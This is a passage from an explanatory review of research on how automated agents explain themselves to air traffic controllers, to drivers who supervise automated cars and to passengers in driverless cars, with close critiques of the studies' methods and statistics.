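The circles helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind was catching up, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers judged Hawk overcautious. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers thought could return to its own navigation, and even with the circles, they could not work out why.

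Controllers found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon. They appreciated seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". The plans are hard to interpret partly because Falcon optimises the routes of all the relevant aircraft together, so one aircraft may turn because of another that is avoiding a third. An accurate display of the reasons for a single turn has to include more traffic than a controller would normally consider.

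### Why safe behaviour could go untrusted

Procter and colleagues found that controllers might not trust an agent that behaved transparently and safely but fell short of their professional standards. Controllers also trusted an agent less when they saw it repeat a mistake.

Carvell and colleagues report that instructors from the NATS training college assessed both agents in simulated exercises, using criteria adapted from those for human trainees. In January 2025, Falcon completed three exercises without letting any aircraft get too close to each other, but the assessor graded its safety "Unsatisfactory" because in several situations it had kept the aircraft apart without ensuring that they would stay apart.

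Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through another's altitude, and the forecast shows them passing 6 nautical miles apart. The climb is safe if the forecast is right, but a trained controller might still stop it 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed, so that they stay separated even if a pilot responds slowly or a radio fails. Hawk's safety was also graded unsatisfactory in January and again in August 2025, although revisions had raised its other grades to satisfactory by August.

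A researcher who counted only losses of separation might therefore mistake a controller's well-founded distrust for under-reliance. Instructors also seem to share the professional standard rather than each applying their own taste. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 exercises, some run by trainees and some by agents. Agreement between their rankings was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and they were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. They agreed more about this standard than the MAHALO participants did about preferred margins.

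Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. The controllers watched the agents but did not have to decide under time pressure whether to accept their instructions.

Experience may eventually reduce the need for explanations. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), Procter quotes a controller who remembers being nervous when automated conflict alerts arrived. Colleagues soon gained confidence in them and learned the few situations in which the alerts were wrong. The operators at Yokkaichi may have lacked this experience of their system's errors.

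### Full histories for review and short displays for live work

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Project Bluebird, proposes separate displays for studying an agent called Mallard and for working with it. Mallard is rule-based and simulates possible manoeuvres before choosing one. When it predicts a conflict, it tries strategies in ranked order, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or making one descend. It accepts the first complete plan that keeps all the traffic apart, including in a simulation where radio contact fails.

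The display for training and review would hold a full history of these decisions. Controllers could move back and forth through it to see how Mallard classified each conflict, which strategy it chose and how that changed the plan. They could also see why the agent did not do something else, which controllers often ask. If an instructor asked why an aircraft had not descended, the record might show that the descent would have created another conflict, or that Mallard never tried it because a higher-ranked strategy worked. In the second case, the instructor would know that the descent might have been just as good.

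The display for live work would show proposed routes, where the next actions will happen, clearances ready to issue and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers could see the reasoning on request. Kent and colleagues argue that showing it all the time would burden them unnecessarily, and the results from the nuclear crews who detected fewer deviations when they had extra displays about an automated agent give this concern some support. The split also fits what Fennedy and colleagues' interviewees wanted.

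A minimal display still has to include whatever controllers need to judge the advice. The MAHALO results suggest that it should show target separation, because controllers can compare one number with their own margin much faster than they can read a decision history. Bluebird's relevant-aircraft circles are similarly quick to check. Controllers would find it harder to see from a route on a screen whether an agent would still be safe if the radio failed, but a short label could show this.

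Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not tested how well they work for controllers. The review display would also be hard to copy for a learned controller, because a neural-network policy has no list of named strategies to record. An investigator would still need methods such as probing or SHAP to find out why the network chose a heading.

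## Drivers who must supervise an automated car

A driver who supervises an automated car may have little training beyond a manual and three seconds to act, so an explanation that would help an air traffic controller can come too late. Controllers train for years and can usually compare advice with a plan of their own.

Experimenters have tested explanations of automated cars given before the drive, during an event and after it. Most of this work used simulators or staged automation on test tracks, so the results show how people respond to a car's messages and apparent abilities, not to a learned policy.

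### What the driver has to do

The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE, runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes what each level requires of the person in the driver's seat.

| | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving (level 2) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and be ready to take over |
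| Conditional automation (level 3) | Drives by itself in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| Driverless operation (levels 4 and 5) | Drives by itself | Nothing |

A level 3 car can include a reason when it signals the driver to take over. Explanations are harder to provide at level 2, because the driver may have to act on a danger that the car has not detected and so cannot warn about.

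Supervising also makes people slower to respond to hazards. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when they drove manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers responded to hazards proactively.

### Messages about what the car is doing and why

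Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested how much a car should tell its driver when it brakes automatically. Their participants, 64 Stanford students aged 18 to 27, drove a simulated 12 km course through town, suburbs and motorway. They drove the car themselves, but it braked on its own for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. This scripted safety function was closer to emergency braking than to a car that steers itself.

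About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking" and another heard "Obstacle ahead". A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing. In the three-level transparency model, the first message gives the action and the second gives the reason.

Drivers preferred to hear only the reason for the car's action. They reported the least anxiety, annoyance and frustration with this message, and the most when they heard both the action and the reason. Messages that included the reason also led drivers to rate the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. But the group that heard both drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for the group that heard only the action. When drivers weren't told the action, adding the reason made no difference to how often they ran over the edge.

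Koo and colleagues think the message "Car is braking" led drivers to treat the car as responsible and become passive even about steering, which the car was not doing. They suggest giving drivers both the action and the reason in critical situations, and only the reason at other times.

This finding rests on only one of six measures. The researchers found no significant differences in the other five, which were collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs and driving time. If messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, there would still be about a 6% chance of at least one interaction as strong as the one they found. The finding is suggestive, but it does not show that a fuller message prevents crashes.

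The result for mood is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports *p* < 0.001, but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. It also says higher scores mean a better mood, yet reports a higher average for the group it describes as least positive. The combined message was also longer, so drivers may simply have disliked having more to listen to.

### How long a reason takes to hear

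At 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second to say and the combined message takes almost three. If the alert starts one second before the car brakes, the driver would hear most of the longer message while the car is braking. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 58 metres in three seconds.

Drivers who have stopped watching the road need early warning of a hazard. Louw et al. (2016) examined where drivers looked after a period of automation and whether they crashed, and recommend that automated cars direct attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a possible collision. At 70 km/h, the car would have to recognise the hazard from almost 120 metres away.

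One way to save time is to let the driver ask for the reason. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, compared two spoken agents in a simulator with 30 drivers. One announced an upcoming event and gave the reason only if the driver asked. The other gave both at once. One group of drivers heard agents that were always accurate, and the other group heard agents that were accurate 67% of the time.

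Drivers found the agent that gave information on demand more natural than the one that gave everything at once, and thought it responded faster. They obeyed the on-demand agent's takeover requests less often when its information was unreliable, but reliability made no difference to how often they obeyed the other agent.

Drivers relied less on a less reliable agent, but this does not show that their trust was well calibrated. Ignoring a takeover request can be dangerous even when the agent has described the situation wrongly, because the car may still be unable to continue. Taylor, Wang and Jeon also found no change in drivers' reported trust, even though their behaviour differed.

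Their review of earlier work also supports brief explanations. Under time pressure, people who received an agent's plan, reasoning and forecast together trusted it more but had poorer situation awareness and performed worse than people who received only the plan and forecast. This supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a display can omit the reasoning when time is short. In another study in the review, longer spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of a highly reliable collision-avoidance system.

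More information can make people feel better informed than they are. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) compared eight ways of presenting a takeover situation with a no-information baseline in an online study of 225 people. Participants gave higher subjective ratings when they had the information, but abstract information did not improve their performance on an objective test of situation awareness.

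An explanation given after the takeover avoids the time limit. In a 2018 simulator experiment, 40 drivers each went through three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Half of the drivers received a reason for each takeover. They felt that they understood the system better, but the reasons made no difference to trust or acceptance. Ratings of trust and understanding cannot show whether the reasons left drivers any better prepared for the next takeover.

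### Detail, age and the time to learn

Detailed explanations tend to do better in studies that remove the time pressure. In *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Hermann, Nierobisch and colleagues, 2023), people watched videos of three driving scenarios from the driver's viewpoint, with two explanations of different detail for each. The more detailed explanations generally led to a better user experience and more confidence in the system.

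These explanations were meant partly to stop drivers from steering against the car during an automated manoeuvre. But someone watching a video cannot steer, so higher confidence does not show that a driver would let the manoeuvre continue.

Hermann and colleagues also discuss whether age and attitudes to technology affected the ratings. Older drivers may want more explanation of unfamiliar functions but need longer to process it during an emergency. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, which included nobody over 27, cannot represent older drivers who may react more slowly. Their results with students are therefore a poor guide to which message is safest for a driver of 75.

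A more recent study makes it seem even less likely that one kind of message is always best. In one experiment in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) used an AI coach to teach people to drive a racing car in a full-motion simulator. The coach gave groups different combinations of "what" and "why" information, in different forms, such as a racing line projected onto the track. Kaufman concludes that designers should fit such messages to the task, to whether people see or hear them, and to how much a learner can take in.

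His participants drove again after observing the coach, so they could use what they had learned. The same reason is far less useful to a driver who first hears it three seconds before a collision. Designers could therefore put detailed explanations into lessons and reviews and keep messages during driving short, much as Kent and colleagues propose for air traffic controllers.

### Showing that the car is unsure

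Drivers can use a display of the car's uncertainty without knowing the reason for that uncertainty. They only have to see that it has risen and look up at the road.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a display that showed the car's uncertainty as seven bars behind the steering wheel. Participants who could see the bars took over driving faster than those who could not, and could also spend longer on other activities. The display may have helped them decide when they could safely look away.

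*Automation Transparency* describes a later simulator study in which a visual display showed drivers several levels of the automation's uncertainty. The display helped drivers match their trust to the automation, notice more of the situation before it became critical, and take over more safely. Eye tracking showed that they adjusted where they looked as the level changed. But the display also increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Drivers have to keep checking such a display to benefit from it, which takes some of the attention that the automation was meant to free.

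The greater risk is that the car will make an error without signalling any uncertainty. In a simulator, experimenters know when a failure is coming and can make the display reflect it. On a real road, a trained vision system may miss an object and indicate no uncertainty.

Drivers who learn to look up only when the display changes could miss more of the car's failures than they would without a display. As an invented example, suppose drivers catch 70% of failures without a display. With one, they catch 95% of the failures it signals but only 40% of the others, because they look away in between. If the display signals 80% of failures, they catch 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84% overall. If it signals half, they catch 67.5%, less than the 70% they would catch without it. In this example, the display improves safety only if it signals more than about 55% of failures.

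### Instructed drivers who still hit the obstacle

Designers can also warn drivers before they set off about what the car will not notice. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees. A specially equipped Volvo, with a safety driver on board, followed another car for about 30 minutes and kept its lane and distance almost perfectly. The car in front then swerved, revealing an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable replica of a car. Participants could also have seen the obstacle briefly from a bend several seconds earlier, so it was not a complete surprise.

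In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only a short instruction to supervise, and the car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. When asked to brake after the car had stopped, this driver pressed the accelerator.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their responsibility for supervising it. Sixty received half an hour of training with videos, which stated that the car would not detect objects on the road. All of them received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained group also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

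| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed, although they were looking at the obstacle. Many of them said that they had expected the car to deal with it, or had realised too late that it would not. In interviews, some pointed to how well the car had driven until then, and that half hour of faultless driving had apparently influenced them more than their half hour of training.

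The first two rows of the table give the closest comparison between a short explanation and a detailed one. The crash rates were 31% and 27%, although the reminders also differed slightly. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups may also have been too small to reveal a larger effect. Detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14% would take about 130 drivers in each group, even with a 20% chance of missing it. Victor and colleagues also had no group that faced the obstacle without any explanation of the car's limits, so their results show that instruction did not prevent every crash but cannot show whether it prevented some.

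*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 76 drivers' reactions in more detail. Those who crashed were generally slower to show surprise, take hold of the wheel, steer and brake. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. But drivers gave this rating after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing.

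Participants may have been less cautious on the test track than they would be in traffic. Test leaders sat in the car, and some participants said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. Even so, the experiment shows a limit of the messages that Koo and colleagues tested. A car can announce "Obstacle ahead" only if it has detected the obstacle, and the drivers on the test track had to respond to one that their car was not designed to detect.

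### The crash in Mountain View

A driver may know about a car's fault from experience and still fail to respond to it. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X with its driver-assistance system engaged left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It hit a barrier where an exit splits off, and the driver died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2020 that the driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same place on earlier trips. On the day of the crash, a game was active on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the final six seconds. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The Board attributed the steering error to the system's limitations, and concluded that the driver did not respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on the system.

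The driver knew where the fault occurred and which way the car would turn, which was more specific than anything a manual could have told him. But this knowledge could protect him only if he was watching the road and remembered it at the right moment. Because he had noticed the problem in time before, he may even have felt reassured that he would notice it again.

The Mountain View crash shows that knowing about a specific fault does not always prevent over-reliance. One crash cannot show how often such knowledge fails, because investigators study the driver who hit the barrier, not those who know of a similar fault and take the wheel whenever they approach it. The Mountain View driver was probably not looking at the barrier, unlike the drivers in the test-track crashes, who looked at the obstacle and expected the car to act.

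A reminder at the right place might help drivers who forget where they had to correct the car. The car could record where its driver had corrected the steering and announce on the next approach, "You took over here last week." This would not require identifying the cause of the mistake. Drivers would still have to hear the message and act on it, and frequent warnings about harmless corrections could teach them to ignore it.

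### Monitoring the driver

With driver monitoring, the car checks whether drivers are watching the road or holding the wheel and warns them if they are not, so it does not rely on them remembering an explanation. On the Swedish test track, a person in the back seat did the monitoring by watching a video of the driver's face and triggering reminders according to fixed rules.

The reminders were good at getting drivers to look at the road. With the manual and reminders, none of the 16 drivers in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of 30 in the first. Part of the improvement may have come from the manual. But the five drivers who hit the bag had looked at the road throughout the last five seconds.

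Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, as did seven of the 30 trained drivers without it. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the requirement did not make drivers respond earlier. A camera that tracks where a driver is looking cannot detect whether the driver expects the car to brake.

Patterns over a whole drive may reveal more. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the test-track participants to develop an algorithm for predicting who would crash. Pipkorn and colleagues report that crashing was associated with looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze fixed on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. Low attention to the road was the most common pattern, occurring in 70% of the drivers who crashed. A simple monitor would miss the fixed gaze because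 it would rate a driver who stares straight ahead as fully attentive. The algorithm would have to work on new drivers before a manufacturer could rely on it.

Drivers can more easily pass steering-wheel checks without supervising the car properly. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user said that while listening to music or talking on the phone, they forgot "the nudging" that the car required. The car beeped and then switched its automation off. Another user found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging the system. In the Mountain View investigation, the Safety Board criticised using steering-wheel pressure to measure engagement, because a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention to the road.

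Monitoring is still the better safeguard against distraction, because it works even on drivers who never read the manual or have forgotten it. Explanation can correct a driver's mistaken expectations of the car, which monitoring cannot detect, but even half an hour of training did not do this reliably. Designers could combine the two by adding the relevant limit to a reminder. Instead of "Keep eyes on road", the car might display "Watch the road. This car does not brake for objects in the lane." An experiment could give half the drivers the ordinary reminder and half the longer one, then compare how many in each group hit an obstacle.

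A takeover request changes the driver's task more than either safeguard does. In another test-track experiment, the car asked drivers to take over before the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal roadworks. Every driver switched off the automation well before the roadworks, and nobody crashed. The request spared drivers from having to work out that the car needed help, but it required the car to detect this itself.

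Victor and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still in charge. Researchers have tried the second approach in a simulator where the person drives and the automation takes control only when a camera finds them distracted. These drivers would need to know little about how the automation works, because they would never have to supervise it.

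## Passengers and the specificity of explanations

Nobody expects a passenger in a driverless car to supervise it. The car may have no pedals, and even if it has a stop button, the passenger doesn't have to watch the road to know when to press it. An explanation therefore mainly affects how the ride feels.

Over-reliance also means something different for a passenger than for a supervising driver. A passenger decides whether to get in, fall asleep or end the trip early, so over-reliance means riding in a car that is more dangerous than the passenger believes. Under-reliance means refusing a car that is safer than the alternatives. The experiments below mostly asked people how they felt during or after a ride, so they provide evidence about comfort rather than safety.

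### Three rides in a simulated driverless car

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study in which 39 people rode in a simulated driverless car. The researchers varied how precisely the car named the things it was reacting to. Participants sat in an arcade seat with a steering wheel and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a city from inside the car and tracked their eyes. They were 18 to 59 years old, and 28 had a driving licence, but only two had ridden in an automated vehicle.

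After two minutes of manual driving to get used to the simulator, each participant took three automated rides in varying order. The rides lasted 4 to 5.5 minutes, at speeds below 30 mph. Participants could not take control, but they could press a button on the wheel whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

The car spoke its explanations aloud. Some announced what was nearby ("motorbike crossing my lane") and others gave the cause of an action ("Stopping because motorbike is crossing my lane"). Software drafted these sentences from driving data and fixed rules:

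1. A decision-tree model, trained on annotated driving data, predicted the car's action from a description of its surroundings.
2. The software compared this prediction with what the simulated car actually did.
3. If the two matched, it traced the tree's path to the prediction, used a version of SHAP to score the features along that path, and kept the important ones.
4. If they did not match, it used fixed rules and the simulator's own record of the scene to choose which road user or signal to mention.
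5. A template turned the result into a sentence with the action, the road user or signal, what it was doing and where it was.

The researchers then edited the wording and timing, and added detection errors. The car followed a predefined path, so the experiment tested responses to staged driving with partly learned explanations. The explanations were not necessarily faithful, because the tree model predicted the car's actions but did not choose them. An explanation could describe the scene correctly without giving the actual cause of a stop.

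### How vague wording hides an error

For one of the three rides, the researchers made every sentence vague. They called pedestrians "road users", and everything else that moved, including bicycles, a "vehicle". They called traffic lights "traffic signs" and did not mention their colour. In the other two rides, the car named the type of road user and the state of the light.

The table compares the two kinds of wording. Some of the sentences come from the experiment, and the others follow its wording rules.

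| What is there | Vague | Specific and correct | Specific, with a detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car in front | "Vehicle ahead on my lane" | "Car ahead on my lane" | "Van ahead on my lane" |
| A pedestrian crossing | "Stopping because road user is crossing my lane" | "Stopping because pedestrian is crossing my lane" | "Stopping because cyclist is crossing my lane" |
| A green light | "Moving because of the traffic sign on my lane" | "Moving because traffic light is green on my lane" | "Moving because traffic light is switched off on my lane" |

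If the system mistakes a car for a van, a passenger who looks through the windscreen can tell that "van ahead" is wrong, but "vehicle ahead" is still true and doesn't reveal the mistake. The vague and specific explanations are about the same length and equally deep, since both give the action and its cause, so comparing them comes closer to isolating specificity than the air traffic experiment did.

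Vague wording hides an error only if the real object and the mistaken one share a label. Under the study's rules, a pedestrian is a "road user" but a bicycle is a "vehicle", so a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist would have produced "vehicle is crossing my lane", which is visibly wrong. The researchers could prevent this by editing the sentences, but a real car would need categories broad enough to cover its likely mistakes. Even "road user ahead" would reveal the error if the car braked for a shadow.

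Some of the vague wording was also odd, since people do not usually call a traffic light a traffic sign. After the ride with vague explanations, six of the 39 participants called them unintelligible and five called them vague. A more natural general phrase, such as "Stopping at the junction", might have worked better.

### Safety, anxiety and the wish to take control

The two rides with specific wording differed in how often the explanations contained detection errors. In the nearly accurate ride, one of 22 explanations did, a rate based on published figures for real detection software. In the faulty ride, 12 of 24 did. None of the errors affected the driving, and the car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

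| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), the researchers expected passengers to feel safer with vague explanations, but perceived safety and anxiety were almost the same in the vague and nearly accurate rides. The abstract of a preprint claimed that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. The published abstract dropped this claim, which the average safety ratings of 4.89 and 4.93 would not have supported.

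Frequent visible errors had a much clearer effect. Anxiety was more than a point higher in the faulty ride than in either of the others (*p* = 0.003 and 0.01 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). Passengers also felt less safe than in the nearly accurate ride. The vague ride was the longest, so button presses are compared per minute. Passengers pressed the button about 0.4 times a minute in both the vague and nearly accurate rides, and about 1.1 times a minute in the faulty one.

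Their comments fit these results. After the faulty ride, 25 of the 39 described the explanations as implausible, compared with three after the nearly accurate ride. Eight mentioned feeling anxious and six distrust. But seven still said they felt safe, and some praised the car for detecting obstacles and responding properly even when it named them wrongly.

The evidence about passengers' wish to take control is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the wish was stronger in the faulty ride than in the vague one, with an adjusted *p* of 0.017, but the published rankings give 0.017 before adjustment and about 0.05 after it. The difference between the faulty and nearly accurate rides was not significant, so the experiment does not show that passengers wanted control more because the car made more errors.

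The earlier paper *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza et al., 2023) concluded that specific wording by itself makes passengers want control. It compared rides with vague and specific explanations and found a significant difference in the wish to take control (*p* = 0.037). This does not appear to be independent evidence, because the sample and the averages match those of the later paper's vague and nearly accurate rides. The 2023 paper also gives average ranks above 2 for perceived safety in both rides, which is impossible if participants had only two rides to rank. Adjusting its result for the three comparisons that three rides allow would raise *p* to about 0.11.

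The 2023 paper also concludes that both kinds of explanation helped passengers feel safer and less anxious. But neither paper included a ride without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped.

Another weakness of the experiment is that each kind of explanation had its own route through the simulated city. The routes overlapped and contained similar events, but part of the extra anxiety in the faulty ride could have come from its traffic. Five participants commented on aggressive manoeuvres after that ride, compared with one after the vague ride. The errors were probably still the main cause, because the difference in anxiety was large and comments about wrong explanations were common.

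### Is the anxiety a harm?

In this experiment, the anxiety served no purpose. Passengers who heard 12 errors were as safe as those who heard one, and they had no controls with which to act on the information. One passenger wrote that the car "says many things that were not right and misleading". This passenger wanted to look at the buildings but, because of the errors, kept checking that the car was making the right decisions, as a supervising driver would.

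The eye-tracking data weakly support this. The researchers measured how far each passenger's gaze was from that of a researcher who had taken the same rides while watching the lane and the road users the car named. On average, passengers' gaze was closest to the researcher's in the faulty ride, as it would be if they were watching the road more carefully. But the paper's discussion describes gaze as straying more in that ride, and neither of the two gaze measures correlated with anxiety.

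The passengers' anxiety was arguably a fitting response, because they could not know the errors were harmless. A car that misidentifies half of what it names would normally be cause for concern. Omeiza and colleagues point out that a car has to identify obstacles correctly to respond properly, because similar-looking road users can move differently. In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers less than 3 metres and a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers 10, so a car that confuses them could misjudge where to stop.

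One passenger's comment shows the risk of hiding such errors. This person felt less anxious with the vague explanations because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". But those explanations were correct more often only because they claimed less. They would have sounded just as reassuring if the car's perception had been as poor as in the faulty ride, so this passenger had less reason to feel calm than the others had to feel anxious.

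Passengers' anxiety is appropriate if it rises and falls with the real risk. They were no more anxious when one explanation in 22 was wrong than when the wording hid every error, so they do not seem to be alarmed by an isolated error. The researchers suggest that anxiety may rise sharply above some threshold, but they tested only two error rates, and the results fit a steady increase equally well. An experiment with several error rates could distinguish between these patterns. It would also need to include some errors that affect the driving, because if passengers were equally anxious about harmless and dangerous errors, the explanations would frighten them without doing much to help them judge the risk.

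Passengers without controls can still act on a justified worry by ending the trip, reporting the fault or choosing another service next time. If an explanation is vague, they lack the information they need to do so.

A car can hide its errors from passengers and still report them to developers and remote operators. Omeiza and colleagues note that developers can use specific explanation logs to improve a car's perception, and that knowing about imperfections can help remote operators recognise when to take control. A car could therefore record "cyclist, probably misidentified" for its engineers while telling the passenger "Stopping for someone crossing".

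It might be better to make the wording only as specific as the car's confidence allows. For example, the car could say "cyclist" only when it is at least 95% sure, and otherwise say "someone". If its confidence figures are accurate, no more than about one in 20 of its specific names would be wrong, which is roughly the error rate that left the Oxford passengers no more anxious than vague wording did. Hearing "someone" repeatedly would also give passengers a reason to suspect that the car could not see well. This approach would not work if the car were confidently wrong, and Omeiza and colleagues did not test it.

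### More detail and the feeling of control

A car's explanations can also make passengers feel more in control than they are. In *Balancing transparency and control* (2025), Peintner, Manger and colleagues tested this with 44 people, who rode in a driverless (level 4) car in virtual reality. They compared explanations with low, medium or high detail against a baseline with no explanations. The Oxford experiment had no such baseline.

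More detailed explanations improved user experience, acceptance and satisfaction with the explanations. Passengers also felt more in control, although they could not actually control the car, and they had less desire to take control. Peintner and colleagues interpret this as an "illusion of control", a bias in which people overestimate their influence over a system or their understanding of it.

Passengers' wish to take control tended to rise with specific wording in the Oxford experiment, but fell with more detail in the study by Peintner and colleagues. The results do not necessarily conflict. The Oxford researchers compared two ways of naming the same things and deliberately exposed errors, whereas Peintner and colleagues varied how much explanation passengers received, starting from none. A passenger may relax on learning why the car is slowing down but want to take over on hearing that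 it has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. The increase in the Oxford experiment between the vague and nearly accurate rides was also small enough to be due to chance.

Whether the feeling of control is harmful depends on what the passenger could do. In a car with no controls, someone who feels in charge but has no wish to intervene may have a pleasant ride. The feeling could also be partly reasonable, because someone who can predict a car's next move may describe this as being in control. The feeling becomes a safety problem if a detailed explanation makes passengers less inclined to do something they need to do, such as press an emergency stop.

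Peintner and colleagues suggest that designers could use explanations to reduce people's desire to intervene. This would help in a car that drives more safely than its passenger, but the same explanations could make people equally passive in a car that doesn't. Such explanations would be dangerous in a car that needs supervision, since some drivers on the Swedish test track already intervened too late. Peintner and colleagues also recommend a balanced level of detail to avoid overloading people, although participants' ratings improved as detail increased.

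### Displays on real roads

People in virtual reality know that they cannot be hurt, and they do not feel the car brake. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) therefore tested explanations in real vehicles in natural traffic. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, whose director co-wrote the paper, the researchers used augmented reality and machine learning to simulate what an automated car perceives and attends to. Because the displays showed a simulated view, this study was also partly staged.

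The researchers compared three kinds of visual explanation:

- Perception displays showed what the car had detected around it.
- Attention displays showed which parts of the scene the car was focusing on.
- Combined displays showed both.

They also compared displays that were always on with displays that appeared only in risky situations.

Passengers gave higher ratings for usability, trust, safety and situation awareness when a display showed them what the car perceived, even though it did not explain why the car acted as it did. The display did not add to their mental effort. In a later summary of this research, the group concluded that passengers need to understand what the car is doing more than why, and that perception displays worked better than abstract heatmaps of the car's attention.

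This seems to differ from Koo and colleagues' simulator study, where supervising drivers preferred to hear only the reason for braking. But the distinction between "what" and "why" is less clear on a screen. If a display marks a pedestrian in front of the car and the car then brakes, most passengers can work out the reason. A heatmap over the same street may be closer to the cause of the braking, but passengers have to work out what the colours mean.

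The road study supports only some of the simulator findings. Like Peintner and colleagues' experiment, it suggests that explanations can make passengers more comfortable, and it shows that this can happen in real traffic. It did not compare vague with specific wording, so it cannot confirm that visible errors make passengers anxious on real roads. The effect could be stronger there because a mistake could injure passengers, or weaker because smooth braking would reassure them that the car had responded correctly.

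Perception displays may make errors even easier to notice than spoken explanations do. Each of the Oxford rides with specific wording had 22 or 24 spoken explanations, whereas a display of detected objects can show at any moment that the car has missed a pedestrian or detected a van that isn't there. Passengers trusted the car more when they could see what it detected, but that trust is justified only if the display is accurate. An on-road test with a known rate of detection errors would show whether passengers still trust the car more when they can see its mistakes.

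The studies also disagree about the value of feeling in control. Kim, Yeo and colleagues treat the sense of control that explanations provide as a benefit, because it reduces anxiety and lets people make full use of automation. Peintner and colleagues call much the same feeling an illusion. Who is right may not matter for passengers' comfort, but their safety depends on whether they would still notice and respond if they needed to act.

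### When passengers want an explanation

People do not want every action explained. When researchers asked people how necessary an explanation was for various clips of real driving, their answers tended to agree for near-crashes but differed for ordinary and unusual situations. Any fixed rule about explaining routine events will therefore annoy some passengers. Similar numbers of the Oxford participants found the explanations repetitive when the wording was vague (three) and when it was accurate and specific (four).

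A car could instead time its explanations according to estimated risk. Kim, Yeo and colleagues found that using the estimated probability of a traffic hazard to time a display was particularly useful when passengers felt overwhelmed by information. The screen would stay blank on a quiet road and turn on when a pedestrian stepped off the kerb. Like spoken warnings to supervising drivers, this method fails when the car has not detected the danger.

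Another approach is to look for signs that the passenger wants an explanation. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues collected data on when passengers in automated vehicles wanted one. They report that a model using the vehicle's movements and passengers' physiological states can identify good moments to explain. A jolt followed by a faster pulse might be a better cue than the car's own estimate of risk, because the car can detect the jolt and the pulse without identifying what alarmed the passenger. Passengers would have to accept being monitored in exchange for fewer interruptions.

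Passengers also need to hear the explanation early enough. One Oxford participant wanted it a few metres before the car stopped, to know that it was going to stop. As with messages to supervising drivers, a longer sentence has to start earlier. Seven participants complained about timing after the vague ride, but only one did after each of the other rides. Perhaps passengers who heard "traffic sign" spent longer looking for what the phrase referred to, although the different routes may also have contributed.

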